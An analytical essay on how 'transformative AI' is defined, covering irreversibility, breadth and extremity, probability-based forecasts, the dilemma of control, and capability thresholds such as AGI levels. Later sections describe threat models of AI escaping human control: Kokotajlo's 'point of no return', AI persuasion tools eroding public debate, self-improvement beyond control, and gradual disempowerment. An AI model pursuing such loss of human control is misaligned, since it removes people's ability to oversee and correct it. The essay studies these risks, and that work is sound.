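Irreversibility is the only condition in every row of the table, so the class as a whole has a floor but no ceiling. Cremer and Whittlestone's 2020 definition has the same structure. It adds the word "large", but without a figure and without separating the levels, and this is the main reason it is so broad. All of these would probably pass:

- Armies come to rely on automated defences that react faster than people can, and no country dares to give them up.
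- Hospitals, banks and water companies depend on AI so completely that switching it off would kill people.
- AI takes over most scientific research, and incomes rise tenfold within a generation.
- AI causes human extinction.

These would fail:

- A boom in AI shares makes millions of people richer, and a crash two years later leaves them where they started.
- A country teaches half its children with AI for five years, dislikes the results, and goes back to human teachers, who are still trained and available.

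The teaching experiment would affect far more people's daily lives than the automated defences, yet only the defences meet the irreversibility test. That test measures how long people are stuck with a change, which is a poor guide to how big the change is. A forecaster who says that transformative AI is likely by some date therefore tells us very little unless they specify the level of change, since the prediction could refer to a new balance of military power or to the end of the human species.

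### What changed between the two versions

The 2019 version of the paper had only two levels, transformative and radically transformative. If a change met the irreversibility condition, its level depended on its generality, fundamentality and extremity. The later version kept extremity, replaced the other two dimensions with breadth, and added the narrow level at the bottom.

The 2019 version of the paper counted AI as transformative if it caused irreversible change in a single important domain. But it compared transformative AI to technologies like electricity, which changed nearly every domain. Nuclear weapons would have met the definition even though their effects were not as broad as electricity's. The later version fixed this by adding a lower level for single-domain changes and reserving "transformative AI", now the middle level, for changes across all of society.

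As a result, an AI weapon that permanently changed warfare and nothing else would be transformative AI in the 2019 sense but only narrowly transformative AI in the later one. The 2020 definition, which came between the two, doesn't mention domains, so readers could take it either way. The examples Cremer and Whittlestone give with it, such as AI that manages safety-critical infrastructure, suggest they meant to include fairly narrow changes.

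### Electricity as a model

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg made the idea well known in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), which describes technologies that spread through the economy, keep improving, and prompt further innovation in the industries that use them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies nearly the same three tests and concludes that AI passes them all.

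These tests don't establish that AI has already reached the middle level. They apply to AI as a whole, whereas Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify particular technologies and applications. A program that detects card fraud, for example, is part of a general-purpose technology but isn't transformative itself. A technology can also pass such tests without changing society much.

Lasers are the best example. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define these technologies by six technical traits:

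- They develop together with a cluster of supporting technologies.
- They make many further inventions possible.
- Some of those inventions typically transform the economy, politics or society.
- They have no close substitutes.
- They have a wide array of applications.
- They start out crude and become more complex.

Lasers qualify by this list, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them and many developments would have been impossible without them. But they never disrupted the wider economy as most such technologies have. Bekar and colleagues think this is because lasers fitted into the existing economy without much reorganisation. Factories, by contrast, had to change a great deal to benefit from electricity. Steam-powered machines took their power from a central drive shaft, and the ones that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own electric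 motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped to make Ford's assembly line possible.

Other economists define general purpose technologies partly by their effects. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, require a technology to be important enough to have a lasting effect on the economy as a whole, which would exclude lasers. Bekar and colleagues object that if only technologies with large effects count, nobody can ask whether technologies of this kind always have large effects, or why some don't. The same objection applies to transformative AI, because researchers who want to know which kinds of AI change society first need to describe those kinds in some other way.

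The two ideas overlap most in the trait of having no close substitutes, which resembles one of the conditions for irreversibility. Bekar and colleagues imagine taking electricity away and letting people use the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope. The economic historian Alexander Field had offered the felt-tipped pen as an example of a "general-purpose" innovation that achieved little. Bekar and colleagues think the pen doesn't qualify because people have many other things to write with. It would fail the test of practical irreversibility for the same reason.

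Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require only that a transformative technology have the potential to change society, while Bekar and colleagues require more than potential for a general-purpose technology. They exclude hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right traits, because nobody made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. They also say that the computer clearly wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no exact date in between. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, the computer could already have been transformative in 1950.

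### Narrow but extreme changes

The three levels form a single ladder because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume that breadth and extremity rise together. If they can vary separately, there are four combinations. Here each has an example of a change that would be very hard to reverse:

| | Less extreme | More extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | narrowly transformative (ultrasound scans in pregnancy) | no level of its own (nuclear weapons) |
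| Broad | transformative (electricity) | radically transformative (industrial revolution) |

Nuclear weapons are the framework's model for its lowest level and also the obvious example of the combination it leaves out. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares explosives by how much TNT would do the same job. Over about a thousand years, the figure for the best explosives rose from around 0.5 to 2. For the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, it was around 4,500. The jump equals about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

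But a leap in a technical measure doesn't necessarily bring an extreme change in society. Grace also describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which ran at a loss for years and was later used to lay telegraph cable. The German army's Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it made little difference to the First World War. The choice of measure matters even for nuclear weapons, since AI Impacts found, on weak evidence, no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness.

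The relevant measure is presumably how much nuclear weapons changed relations between states, and scholars disagree about that. Many analysts expected nuclear-armed countries to compete less intensely. Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, point out that these countries kept forming alliances, running arms races and manoeuvring for strategic territory. If Lieber and Press are right, nuclear weapons have so far changed those relations less than their explosive power would lead one to expect, and they fit the lowest level fairly well.

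But the framework classifies AI by what it could do, and by that standard nuclear weapons, its model for narrowly transformative AI, arguably meet the conditions for radically transformative AI. A large nuclear war could drastically cut life expectancy and income across the world, and these are the measures that define the top level. Muehlhauser thinks the benefit of preventing such a war would probably be vastly larger than that of a universal cure for cancer, as would the impact of AI that could automate most human labour. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone could reply that they meant the change nuclear weapons have actually brought, but then they would be judging old technologies by their effects and new ones by their potential.

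The assumption that extreme changes are also broad has some merit, because extreme changes tend to spread. A nuclear war would start in one domain and reach farming, trade and medicine within weeks, so a narrow but extreme change may not stay narrow. Still, the assumption has exceptions even among broad technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, while information technology seemed more "revolutionary" as a technology. A single scale can't show that each was ahead in one respect.

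People may read the levels as an order of priority and so rank an AI weapon that could kill hundreds of millions of people below an office assistant that makes everyone somewhat more productive. Stating breadth and extremity separately would avoid this and add only a few words.

Nuclear weapons are also a weaker example of irreversibility than they seem. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing a bomb takes skills that people learn from one another, not from documents alone. If design work stopped and the last designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented", and governments might have to reinvent them. Governments would still know that a bomb is possible, so they would still have reason to fear that a rival was building one. AI would be harder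 to uninvent, because people can copy and run a trained model without the skills needed to make it.

### What the two revolutions have in common

The changes that followed the industrial revolution easily meet the top level's condition. Muehlhauser estimates that world life expectancy varied by perhaps five years between 1000 BCE and the industrial revolution, and that by 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World GDP per person reached $6,539 in 2000, more than thirty times its pre-industrial peak. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social life, which many people would consider most important, and accepts that the industrial revolution may not have been the main cause of the gains.

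The agricultural revolution is a stranger model because it may have made people's lives worse. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) describes the usual pattern as a population boom with worse health, as people changed their diet and lived closer to animals and to each other's waste. The paper adds that in many regions the contrast between hunter-gatherers and farmers was much weaker. Karnofsky uses this revolution as a benchmark in defining transformative AI, but guesses on the blog Cold Takes that quality of life fell noticeably.

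*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* sets out a theory in which early farming populations grew by 1% to 2% a year until deaths caught up with births. Even at 1%, a population doubles in about 70 years. This growth also helps explain why the change to farming was hard to reverse, because a region that had filled up with farmers held more people than hunting and gathering could feed.

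The agricultural revolution qualifies only if the measures of "progress and well-being" include things like population, or if a fall in well-being counts as well as a rise. The second reading seems right, since transformative AI can be harmful. The revolution also shows that an "extreme" change doesn't have to be fast. According to *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*, the move to growing cereals took several thousand years, so hardly anyone would have noticed it within a lifetime.

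Neither revolution came from a single technology. The 2019 paper names the domestication of plants and steam power as the driving technologies, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830, by which time the industrial revolution is usually considered over. The 2019 paper leaves the question of why steam led to a larger change than electricity for later research.

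This makes the top level hard to apply. It is meant for "an AI technology or application", but it is modeled on two clusters of inventions that built on each other over generations. Perhaps only a whole era of AI, rather than any single system, could be radically transformative. The best argument against that is Karnofsky's example of AI that does the work of scientists, because we might credit the whole cluster's impact to a system that could invent the rest of it.

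### Reversing what seemed irreversible

AI can also reach the top level by reversing trends that people had thought practically irreversible, such as the inequalities left by colonialism. The breadth condition rules out trivial cases. If AI tutors revived a dying language, they would reverse a seemingly permanent trend but wouldn't change most important aspects of life.

Later technology may undo such changes, so a claim that a change is practically irreversible has to specify a date. If no group could undo a country's dependence on AI in 2035, but a better system made it easy to undo in 2060, the AI of 2035 would still have been transformative for the people who had to decide whether to risk that dependence.

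Even with a date, the highest level poses a puzzle. An AI system that could reverse any trend in society could presumably reverse its own effects too, so those effects would not meet the condition of irreversibility that every level shares. The answer depends on who controls the system. If everyone could use it to undo changes they disliked, very little would be irreversible any more. If one government controlled it, only that government could undo most changes, and the system's effects would be as irreversible as ever for everyone else.

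### Whether the levels come in order

The definitions don't require narrower or milder changes to come before wider or more extreme ones. The 2019 paper uses the term "radical shift" for the case where radically transformative AI appears without any lesser transformation before it, for example from a secret research project. It judges this very unlikely because, in the past, transformative technologies have always come before radical transformations. But there have been only two radical transformations, and neither involved a technology that might improve itself.

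Forecasts of automation also don't determine how wide or large a change has to be to count as transformative. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. The lower level has to come first, because a system that can do 99% of tasks can already do 90% of them. But a change in one part of society doesn't have to include a change in another, so AI could transform the whole economy before it had any lasting effect on warfare.

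*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts two paths. In one, AI progresses steadily and is regulated gradually, as electricity was. The other is a rupture in which AI systems improve themselves beyond human control. Proposed signs of the steady path include that simple scaling models keep predicting performance and that computing power, energy and data remain constraints. Makrehchi expects a mixture, in which society can govern AI's typical effects but the worst risks could still be of a different kind.

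If lesser changes come first, governments get some practice before the largest ones, but the lesser changes could also be dangerous. The 2019 paper warns that AI below the top level might contribute to a permanent catastrophe, especially by worsening the risks from biotechnology or nuclear weapons. After such a catastrophe, AI might never reach the top level.

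## How an AI system's potential becomes a change in society

Breadth, extremity and irreversibility all describe changes, but definitions of transformative AI often have to classify systems that haven't changed anything yet. Whether a system changes society depends on many decisions by people other than its developers.

Suppose a company builds AI that can settle small legal claims, such as disputes over deposits and unpaid bills, as well as an experienced judge can. It would permanently change the courts only after a chain of steps:

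1. **Ability:** the system decides claims accurately.
2. **Product:** the company sells it at a price courts can pay and accepts liability for its mistakes.
3. **Adoption:** the justice ministry buys it, and parliament makes its rulings binding.
4. **Adjustment:** courts rewrite their procedures and stop training judges for this work.
5. **Entrenchment:** people file ten times as many claims because filing has become so cheap, and human judges could no longer cope with them all.

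Only the first step is mainly about the AI. Whether a product follows depends partly on cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. He imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Nobody would use it to settle a dispute over a deposit, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Governments in a new cold war might also keep their best systems to themselves.

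Adoption can take much longer than development. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Regulation and the work of fitting AI to each use could lengthen the gap.

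Even after people adopt an AI system, its benefits may be slow to appear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after people have made many complementary innovations.

Entrenchment is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups form with an interest in keeping a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it. Governments can also entrench a technology directly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges, the widths between the rails. Britain settled its "gauge war" with an act of parliament in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones.

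Society can also start to change before the AI has the relevant ability. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. If courts stopped hiring judges because they expected AI to replace judges, the country could run short of judges even if AI never became able to do the job.

### What "potential" means

Definitions of transformative AI use different verbs to link the AI to the change. Karnofsky uses "precipitates", which nobody can apply with confidence until the change has happened. Part of his more detailed definition has the same problem, because AI that can do the work of scientists qualifies only if the technology it develops "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition. Two AI systems that are equally good at science could therefore get different labels because of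 what historians later thought of their inventions.

Dafoe's "could lead to" and Cremer and Whittlestone's "potential to" avoid the wait. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say they emphasise potential because nobody can be certain in advance whether a type of AI will bring about a given level of change. That is true, but "potential" could mean at least three things:

- **Bare possibility.** A spam filter could delete the one email that would have prevented a war. On this reading almost any software has the potential to transform society.
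- **Capacity under the right conditions.** A match can start a forest fire, although nearly all matches burn out harmlessly. This reading is more useful, but only if the writer says what the conditions are. Someone who can choose any conditions they like can make almost any system qualify.
- **A serious chance.** This is probably what most writers mean, but they would need to say how large the chance is.

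A claim about potential is also very hard to prove wrong if it gives no probability or conditions. If the AI judge is still little used in 2060, its promoters can say that it always had the potential to transform the courts and that the courts failed to realize that potential.

### Stating the claim as a probability

A better claim gives the probability of a named change, given a system, a deployment and a period:

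*P(change | system, deployment, period)*

For the AI judge, a forecast might read: "If a country's courts give this system the final word on small claims by 2030, there is a 20% chance that by 2045 the country would need more than five years to return those cases to human judges." People could disagree about the 20% while agreeing on what the forecast means. In 2045, they could estimate how long the return would take from the number of human judges the country had and the time needed to train more.

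Some made-up numbers show why it helps to state the deployment an estimate assumes. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of turning its system into a product. Suppose also that, if each earlier step happens, there is a 40% chance that the courts adopt the product, a 50% chance that they reorganise around it, and a 40% chance that the change becomes entrenched. The chance that all four steps happen is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 7%. If we assume the courts adopt the product, the chance that the change becomes entrenched is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

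A second forecaster might think there is only a 5% chance that the courts would adopt the system. Her overall figure would be below 1%, but she could still agree with the 20%. The two forecasters disagree about parliament and the courts, not about what would happen if the AI were in use. If they had said only whether the system had "transformative potential", they might have argued about the technology instead.

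Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A government keen enough to adopt the AI judge is probably more likely than most to close its training programme for human judges, so multiplying separate guesses about governments in general would give the wrong answer.

This approach has problems. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, so it would often be more honest to give a range. A writer can also choose conditions that already assume the conclusion, such as the courts dismissing every judge on the first day. Somebody still has to decide how probable a change must be for a system to count as transformative. A sensible cut-off would be lower for larger changes, since a 7% chance of human extinction matters far more than a 7% chance of dependence on AI for small claims. Definitions that rely on "potential" leave the cut-off to the reader.

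The diffusion gap in *My AI Opinions* is close to the right form for a claim about transformative AI, because it has a start, an end, periods and probabilities. It would also need an estimate of how hard it would be to give the jobs back to people.

### The same surveillance system in two countries

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that governments with enough money can already carry out widespread surveillance. They say such surveillance appears able to irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, but that whether this happens "depends more on political factors than technological ones".

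Imagine two countries that buy the same software, which recognises faces in street-camera footage and follows people from one camera to the next:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | police need a warrant for each search | police search whenever they like |
| Adjustment | courts reject evidence from unlawful searches | officials use the records to decide who gets jobs and permits |
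| Resistance | opposition parties campaign against the cameras | police detain organisers before they can hold a meeting |
| Reversal | a new government can cancel the contract | nobody who would cancel the contract can win power |

In Country A, reversing the change would cost roughly as much as ending a contract. In Country B, the government uses the software to stop the people who would end its use, so the change is practically irreversible, at least if reversibility requires a single real group to have the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. The same software is therefore narrowly transformative in Country B but not transformative at all in Country A.

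A definition based on potential obscures this difference, because software that could have this effect somewhere counts as transformative everywhere, including in Country A. It would be more informative to say that the software is transformative when a government without independent courts uses it. Politics could also affect the level, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that surveillance might have much wider effects if it led to robust authoritarianism.

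Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter AI laws and strong social protections with the United States' largely voluntary approach. In China, binding rules and the Communist Party's hold over the economy give the state tighter control over how AI spreads. Jedlička therefore expects AI to develop and spread at different speeds in different places, and criticises scenarios that assume a similar rollout everywhere.

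Still, whether politics matters "more" than technology depends on the comparison. If two countries have identical software, any difference between them must come from something else. But if we compare Country B before and after the purchase, the government is the same and the technology explains the difference. The government may always have wanted to follow every dissident but been unable to pay enough people to watch the footage. Karnofsky had this kind of change in mind with his surveillance example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's claim is most convincing once nearly every government can afford the system.

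Country A isn't permanently safe either. A later government would inherit the cameras and could repeal the warrant requirement, so an irreversible change is more likely over thirty years than over three.

### Which technology gets the credit

Country B's police need cameras, cheap data storage and a national database of photographs as well as face recognition. If removing any one of these four would have prevented the change, each seems fully responsible for it. But if the police could have followed people's phones just as easily, removing face recognition would have made no difference, so by the same reasoning it was not responsible at all.

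This problem is even worse for the agricultural and industrial revolutions, neither of which came from a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on Ayres, who counts five major technological transformations since 1770, each produced by a cluster of technologies. The cluster of 1860 to 1900, for example, included steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones and motors.

People also help bring about the changes credited to a technology. Jedlička describes the printing press as a catalyst for the Reformation. Printing allowed religious arguments to reach a mass audience, but its effect depended on political opportunities and on people who organised around those arguments.

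Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be a special case because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This makes it easier to credit AI as a whole with a revolution, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which systems to worry about.

With the probability version of the claim, a forecaster doesn't have to divide the credit among technologies. The forecaster can take the other technologies as given and estimate how much the AI adds. Suppose Country B would have a 15% chance of permanent authoritarian rule with cameras, storage and the photograph database, and a 60% chance if it also had face recognition. Face recognition then adds 45 percentage points. If the police could track phones instead, face recognition would add little, and the forecaster would have good reason to pay more attention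 to phones.

### When it is too late to act

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described what people now call the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people could still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Cremer and Whittlestone say much the same about AI, and this is one of their reasons for wanting early warning signs. A judgment about a system's potential is therefore most useful early on, when the evidence for it is weakest.

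Genus and Stirling emphasise that Collingridge looked for features that make mistakes expensive to correct, such as long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He studied these features in cases including high-rise buildings, nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He advised keeping alternatives available, preferring options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, and deciding in small steps, rather than trying to predict the future better. A justice ministry following this advice might let AI settle one kind of claim in one region while continuing to train judges.

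This suggests that people can sometimes tell that a change will be hard to reverse before they know whether it will be large. The ministry may not know how AI rulings will affect public trust in the law, but it can easily see that it is about to close its only training college for judges.

Competition makes the advice harder to follow. Collingridge thought competition tends to reduce the number of options, because rivals all try to improve the same technology and stop exploring others. A company that keeps its human staff as a precaution may lose customers to one that doesn't.

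Kokotajlo argues that the moment when it becomes too late can come well before the effects are visible. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he says that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to do so. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined to a lab, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger will soon release their own.
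- AI is making so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing it down.
- AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take warnings seriously.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent for a point of no return that comes before economic growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output still seemed to be on its old trend, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to stop Western domination. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and accepts that with AI the point of no return could also come after growth speeds up.

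The colonial precedent shows that people can miss an irreversible change by watching the wrong measure. World output was a poor guide to conquest, but the people being conquered could see it happening. The precedent therefore doesn't show that a change can become irreversible while every measure looks normal, as might happen with the AI in the lab.

Passing a point of no return also usually happens over a period of time. Kokotajlo concedes that people may lose influence gradually, over several years. If so, any date depends on a chosen threshold, such as the chance of changing course falling below 10%. A threshold of 30% could give a much earlier date from the same forecast.

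The idea also exposes a gap in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of practical irreversibility, which applies only to changes that have already occurred and so excludes a future change that nobody can stop. Open Philanthropy does count such changes. When it says that AI could have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution within a few decades, it means that developments in that time could more or less guarantee the impact, even if most of it comes later. This approach is more useful to someone who wants to act early, but it is harder to check because it requires judging whether anything could still prevent the change.

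### Change with no single cause

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state until people lose it permanently. If this happened, it would be hard to identify a decisive moment or an AI system that was responsible.

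Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need citizens whose work keeps the economy going. Cultures that made people unproductive or killed them have tended not to last. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose this reason to look after people.

People can lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. Competition pushes each company and government to hand over more work to AI, and losses of human influence in one area make losses in another more likely. Citizens whose labour has no value have less influence over the state. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, it may persuade them that handing over still more is normal.

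*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single agent or a single defining event. Such a risk is hard to capture with a definition that classifies systems one at a time. A payroll program that replaces four clerks has almost no effect on humanity's future. Every system could fail the test of transformative potential even if all of them together would easily pass it. To cover such cases, the condition in the probability claim has to describe society's total reliance on AI, such as "if AI does nine-tenths of paid work by 2050".

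In his published reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment, meaning AI that doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or end with a few people holding most of the power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own capital, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Only dozens of people would lead the main countries and AI companies. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would know they were about to lose control and would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

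Davidson is probably right that it is easier to see how most people would lose power than how everyone would. But capital and taxes protect people only while the state enforces property rights and spends the money on them, and the state is one of the institutions in question. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't set the rates. Davidson's objection is mostly about who would lose power. AI could be transformative whether most people lost power or everyone did, because a few dozen people holding nearly all the power would also be a large and hard-to-reverse change.

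Davidson also argues that a gradual risk leaves time to respond, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt that better understanding will be enough, since it doesn't make a problem easy to fix.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, especially organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and threshing machines came under attack in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time, because many of the affected workers are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

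Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Workers would therefore have the most power to resist early on, before they had much evidence that they needed to.

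## Defining advanced AI by what it can do

A developer can check whether an AI system meets a capability threshold by testing the system alone, before releasing it. The result applies to that one system, and a law or company policy can refer to it. To apply an impact definition, regulators have to guess what courts, employers and voters will do with the system. A claim like "this AI could permanently change warfare" therefore can't be tested or used in the same way.

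The approach works best for testing whether an AI model helps people make or use weapons. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how testers could ask novices to carry out a mock version of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without an AI model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. If 5% of novices succeeded alone and 30% succeeded with the model, the developer would know that this model raised the success rate by 25 percentage points.

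Some developers name such capabilities in advance and say how evaluation results will affect their decisions about training and release. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy says people who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on these "if-then commitments", because they require nothing until a model has the capability. It adds that the commitments rely on accurate evaluations.

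Measuring what models can do accurately is becoming harder. To show that a model is below a threshold, a company needs a test that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that such tests are getting scarce, although companies justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper bounds on their risk. If a model gets nearly everything right on the hardest test available, its ability could be slightly or far beyond what the test can measure. The evaluation group METR also worries that skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

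### Two definitions of high-level machine intelligence

Researchers also set capability thresholds for AI's general ability, and small differences in wording can make these much higher or lower. In their survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cremer and Whittlestone adapted this definition for their work on canaries. Their version requires only that an AI system, or several together, match an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

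| | Grace and colleagues | Cremer and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|
| Who the AI is compared with | human workers | an average adult |
| How well it must do | better | equally well |
| What it must do | every task | key cognitive measures |
| Cost | lower than a worker's | not mentioned |

An average adult can't remove an appendix or interpret at a trial. A system could match that adult in memory, reasoning and language and still be worse than surgeons and court interpreters at their jobs, so it would meet the second definition but not the first. Forecasts of when AI will meet each definition could easily be many years apart.

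The words "more cheaply" also make the first definition depend on the economy. Suppose a machine does a job better than people do and costs $12 an hour, while workers earn $15. If wages fell to $10, the machine would no longer meet the definition, although its abilities had not changed.

Under Cremer and Whittlestone's footnote, whether HLMI exists depends on what AI is able to do, even if it hasn't been deployed. This suits people who want early warning, since deployment may come years later. It also means that a strike or a law that kept AI out of hospitals would not affect whether HLMI existed. But the footnote describes the ability as performing "every task better than humans workers", which is Grace and colleagues' standard and much higher than the one in the sentence the footnote is attached to. Someone using the definition has to decide which standard to apply.

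### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the range of human abilities, but people disagree about how wide that range is and how well the AI must perform. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how the system compares with people at a given task. Generality is defined by "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

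| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general form. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the example of AlphaGo, which the scheme classes as a narrow virtuoso. They note that the scheme placed general systems from around 2024 only at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

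The grid has only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Their objection is a good one, because an AI that could do all the work of lawyers, accountants and translators, but nothing else, would have to count as either "narrow" like a Go program or "general" like a person.

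Morris and colleagues also wanted to judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment, because legal and social obstacles might hold deployment back. They described deployment on a separate scale, which runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to independent agent. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out that these categories describe choices people make about how to use a system. A hospital could have the same expert-level AI advise its doctors or replace them, with very different effects on the doctors.

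The levels were harder to apply than to describe, because placing an AI at the 90th percentile of skilled adults requires measuring how skilled adults perform on the same tasks, across most of what people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell et al., 2026), a successor framework from Google DeepMind, says that existing efforts still lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

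### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a more exact measure. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on human test results, and which divides intelligence into broad abilities made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of these abilities for AI. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to 10% of the score, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

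| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

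The framework specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and people grade the AI's performance themselves, using the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on the answers, but it also means two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

The total also depends on the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If storing long-term memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each ability, because an AI with a total of 90% could still be unable to remember anything new.

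GPT-5 is now several versions out of date, so its 57% describes the AI of 2025. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so later models' results on open problems would not raise the score. That limit is reasonable in a test of whether AI matches a well-educated adult, but it means AI could change a whole science without changing its score.

The score also penalises AI for reaching a result in an unusual way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, an AI that can't store new memories may reread a whole set of files every time it starts work. They warn that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But where it does work, an employer has no reason to care how the AI remembers, and the worker it replaces still loses their job.

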